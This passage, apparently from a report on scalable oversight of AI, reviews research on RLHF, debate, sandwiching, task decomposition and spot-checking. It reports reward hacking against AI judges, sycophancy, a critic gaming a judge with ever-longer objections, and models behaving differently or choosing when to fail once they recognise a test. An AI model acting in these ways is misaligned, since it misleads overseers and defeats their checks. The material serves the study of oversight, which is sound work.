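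The criticism badly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but it doesn't overturn the finding that people with limited time approved about two-thirds of the trained model's wrong answers about the passages. The repair consisted of giving the model and its judge the text that settles each question, and nobody has such a text for a task with no known right answer.

Later evidence supports the general worry. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems with rewards from a weaker AI judge. As training continued, the judge's approval rose while the share of correct answers fell, which researchers call reward hacking. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes research showing that human raters tend to prefer responses that match a user's beliefs.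 It also mentions that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

Users may also learn little from challenging an answer to test it. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking "Are you sure?" changes a model's answer in 4 to 11 per cent of cases, although the question adds no new information.

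Bowkis and colleagues add that training against human judgment leaves behind the errors that people are least likely to catch. Suppose an AI makes 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones in a batch of reports, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of the obvious errors and 10 per cent of the subtle ones, or 74 in total. If training then removes exactly those 74, the next batch will contain 8 obvious errors and 18 subtle ones, and the reviewers will catch about 9 of the 26. They now miss 65 per cent of the AI's errors, up from 26 per cent. The number of errors they catch has fallen by 88 per cent, but the number the AI makes has fallen by only 74 per cent.

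### Supervision by non-experts

Researchers can study the problem by recreating it in an experiment called sandwiching. They pick a task that experts can judge and non-experts can't. Non-experts supervise an AI on the task using some oversight method, and experts then grade the result. The AI is "sandwiched" between the two groups because it is capable of more than the non-experts can judge but may not do what they want.

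*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies this to people who want software but lack the expertise to specify it fully or verify what they get. It measures an oversight method by how much it closes the gap between results under non-expert and expert supervision. For example, using invented figures, if the AI's documents meet 60 per cent of requirements when non-experts supervise it unaided, 75 per cent when non-experts use the method, and 90 per cent when experts supervise it, the method has closed half the gap.

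Non-experts who can see an AI's answer may find it hard to ignore. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people who made judgments with help from an AI that was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time." It concludes that it is not trivial to give such people meaningful help. As its title suggests, one obstacle is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

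### Debate between models

In debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Debate is meant to help the judge recognise flaws they couldn't find alone, by having the opposing model point them out.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in experiments with 507 people. The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Participants chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single AI argued for one statement, which might be true or false.

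Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent with debate. With consultancy it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could be due to chance. Guessing between two statements gives 50 per cent, so people who forgot their first opinion and tossed a coin would have gained about nine of the 16 points gained with debate. Judging by the percentages, the groups probably had only about 90 and 80 people, so the difference between the final figures of 57.6 and 48.8 could also be due to chance. Combining several people's judgments in a weighted vote worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

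AI judges benefited less consistently from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85 to 79 per cent, though that fall could be due to chance.

Elasky and colleagues may have found why results vary. In their version, one model proposes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. They averaged each judge's accuracy on right solutions and on wrong ones, so a judge couldn't score well by approving everything. On programming and logic puzzles, the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no measurable difference in the other two.

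The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked its objections instead of summarising them. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and that the successful pairings were also the most capable ones.

Some earlier experiments reported better results for debate, but they gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the text, so part of the benefit came from finding evidence rather than better judgment. Many of these experiments also compared debate with a consultant assigned the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges do worse with such a consultant than with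 a debate, but a consultant free to choose its answer would be a fairer comparison.

Debate can also guide training. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a critic attacked each solution before the judge voted on it eight times. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge stayed reliable for much longer than it had without a critic, and accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent instead of 72.6. Training directly on the right answers gave 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap:

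$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6}\approx0.45$$

The gain of two points is modest, but accuracy stayed close to its peak, which matters more because nobody can tell when to stop training without an answer key. The method needed careful adjustment, though. In early attempts the judge favoured longer objections, so the critic wrote longer and longer ones and won almost every time. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also left the critic less room to explain a complicated flaw.

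### Breaking work into checkable parts

An overseer who can't judge a whole report may be able to judge its parts. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes an approach based on this idea, iterated amplification, which builds a training signal for a hard question by combining answers to easier ones. A city council that asks an AI whether to build a bridge could have different people check the soil analysis, the load calculations and the traffic forecast.

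This works only if the parts cover everything that matters and the overseer knows how to combine them. Every part could pass even if the AI never considered flooding. Bowkis and colleagues regard combining the evidence as an unsolved problem because uncertainties are often correlated. Suppose an AI passes five safety studies, each with a 10 per cent chance of passing a dangerous AI. If the studies' errors are independent, the chance that a dangerous AI passes all five is one in 100,000. If they all rely on the same faulty measure, it could be as high as one in ten. An overseer who confirmed that each study was sound, apart from its stated uncertainty, still wouldn't know which figure to use.

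Splitting the work among specialists can help even when none of them could do the whole task. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) estimates an AI's accuracy from what its authors call complementary labels, which say only that a particular answer is wrong. Suppose an AI diagnoses faults that have one of four possible causes, and each engineer can only tell whether a fault belongs to her own area. A manager sends each fault to one engineer at random. If there are $k$ possible causes and the AI names the ruled-out cause in a share $q$ of the cases where an engineer rules one out, then:

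$$\text{accuracy}=1-(k-1)q$$

If engineers rule out their own area in 300 cases and the AI named that area in 20 of them, its estimated accuracy is $1-3\times20/300$, or 80 per cent. The true figure is plausibly between about 71 and 89 per cent, a range nearly twice as wide as 300 full answers would give. The method can therefore replace a missing expert with several narrower ones, but only if each is reliable within her own area.

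### Whether success carries over

Researchers can score these methods only on tasks with known answers, but overseers need them for tasks without known answers. In Hogarth's terms, the experiments are the learning setting and the tasks without known answers are the target setting. Nobody can directly check that the two match, because that would require the missing answers. Any mismatch is also unlikely to be random, since a task usually has an answer key because somebody was able to settle it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, so there is also no record of practical use to learn from.

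The case for optimism is that a method tested on tasks with known answers can work for a reason that also holds when no answer is known. A judge in a debate only has to confirm a flaw that the critic has pointed out, not solve the problem, and a counterexample to a new theorem may be as easy to confirm as one in a textbook. Kenton and colleagues also made their experiment resemble tasks with no known answer. They used the answer key only to measure results, so the training would have gone the same way without it, and the model being trained soon became better at the task than its judge. Critics should improve along with the models they criticize, because the same model plays both roles. An overseer can also look for the conditions that Elasky and colleagues identified. Even when nobody knows the right answer, the overseer can read the transcript to see whether a judge really checks the critic's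 objections.

Researchers can extend this argument by testing a method on harder and harder problems. If it works equally well at every level of difficulty, up to the hardest problems with known answers, it will probably also work on slightly harder ones.

Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect the opposite. As tasks get harder, AI may make mistakes that don't resemble human ones, or rely on arguments that no human can follow. A critic can't help much if the judge can't confirm its objections. Elasky and colleagues cite research on four oversight games in which success rates fell as the supervised system grew stronger, whereas the optimistic argument needs them to hold steady. Kenton and colleagues could confirm that the word limit kept the judge reliable because they had the answers, but someone training a model on open-ended research would have to choose a limit without that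 check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that formal guarantees for debate treat human judgments as defining what is correct. They therefore don't protect against errors in human judgment.

Some models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. If so, two tasks that look identical to the overseer can belong to different settings. A small clue may be enough for a model to recognise a test. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that reveals a test to the model it is examining by naming a file "scheming_test.py". Kirgis and colleagues told their agents outright that they were being evaluated, partly because hiding this from capable models is becoming infeasible. They acknowledge that telling the agents could have affected their behaviour.

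Suppose an AI is wrong on 2 per cent of the tasks it identifies as tests and 10 per cent of the rest. Running 3,000 tests would give a precise estimate of the first error rate but no information about the second. Training on graded exercises could cause this gap without any intention to deceive, by teaching the AI to take more care with similar work. A model that did intend to deceive could choose when to fail, and the tests would then give the most false reassurance about the most serious failures.

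The optimistic case is fairly convincing for tasks slightly harder than those with known answers, as long as a flaw is easy to confirm once somebody points it out. It is much weaker for a judgment such as whether a large body of research shows that an AI is safe, where no single objection settles the question and a mistake could do great harm before anyone noticed.

Experiments can come closer to tasks with no known answer by using questions whose answers exist but are still secret, as Kirgis and colleagues did with unpublished papers. The First Proof challenge, which OpenAI describes in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), set ten research-level problems that mathematicians had already solved. An experiment could have non-experts judge an AI's proofs with the help of a debate before the mathematicians give their verdict. If they judged well, that would be better evidence than success on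 an old benchmark, though it wouldn't cover questions that no expert can settle.

### What an overseer can do now

An overseer can start by checking a random sample of the work in depth. People don't naturally do this. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which participants oversaw an AI that graded student tests. Most set out to regrade every test themselves, while others looked for extreme cases or picked tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. Regrading everything loses the benefit of using the AI, and hand-picked cases can't be used to estimate the error rate in the rest.

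A thorough check needs an expert with enough time to find a subtle mistake, which means more than the three minutes that Wen and colleagues allowed. Even then, as with the auditor's invoices, a small sample with no errors can come from a set that has many. If each of OpenAI's 372 families has one main result, about 216 of those results have no Lean version. If experts checked a random 30 of these and found no errors, they still could not rule out errors in as many as 19 of the 216.

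The overseer can also require output in a form someone can check. A mathematician can ask for a Lean proof, a lawyer for the exact passage that supports each claim, and a software manager for code that colleagues can read and test with cases the AI hasn't seen. It is worth writing down what each check covers. The agents in the research experiment supplied a script that reproduced all their results, which showed where the numbers came from but not whether the experiments answered the question. If no checkable form exists, the overseer can ask a strong second model for one independent critique and then check its specific objections, without treating its verdict as a vote.

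Decisions should depend as little as possible on AI work that no one has checked. A drug company could use an unchecked AI literature review to choose which ten papers its scientists read first, since a bad choice wastes only a few days, but it shouldn't use the review to set a dose. The overseer should also record which results depend on which others. One sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts, and it would have done more harm if other people had already built on them.
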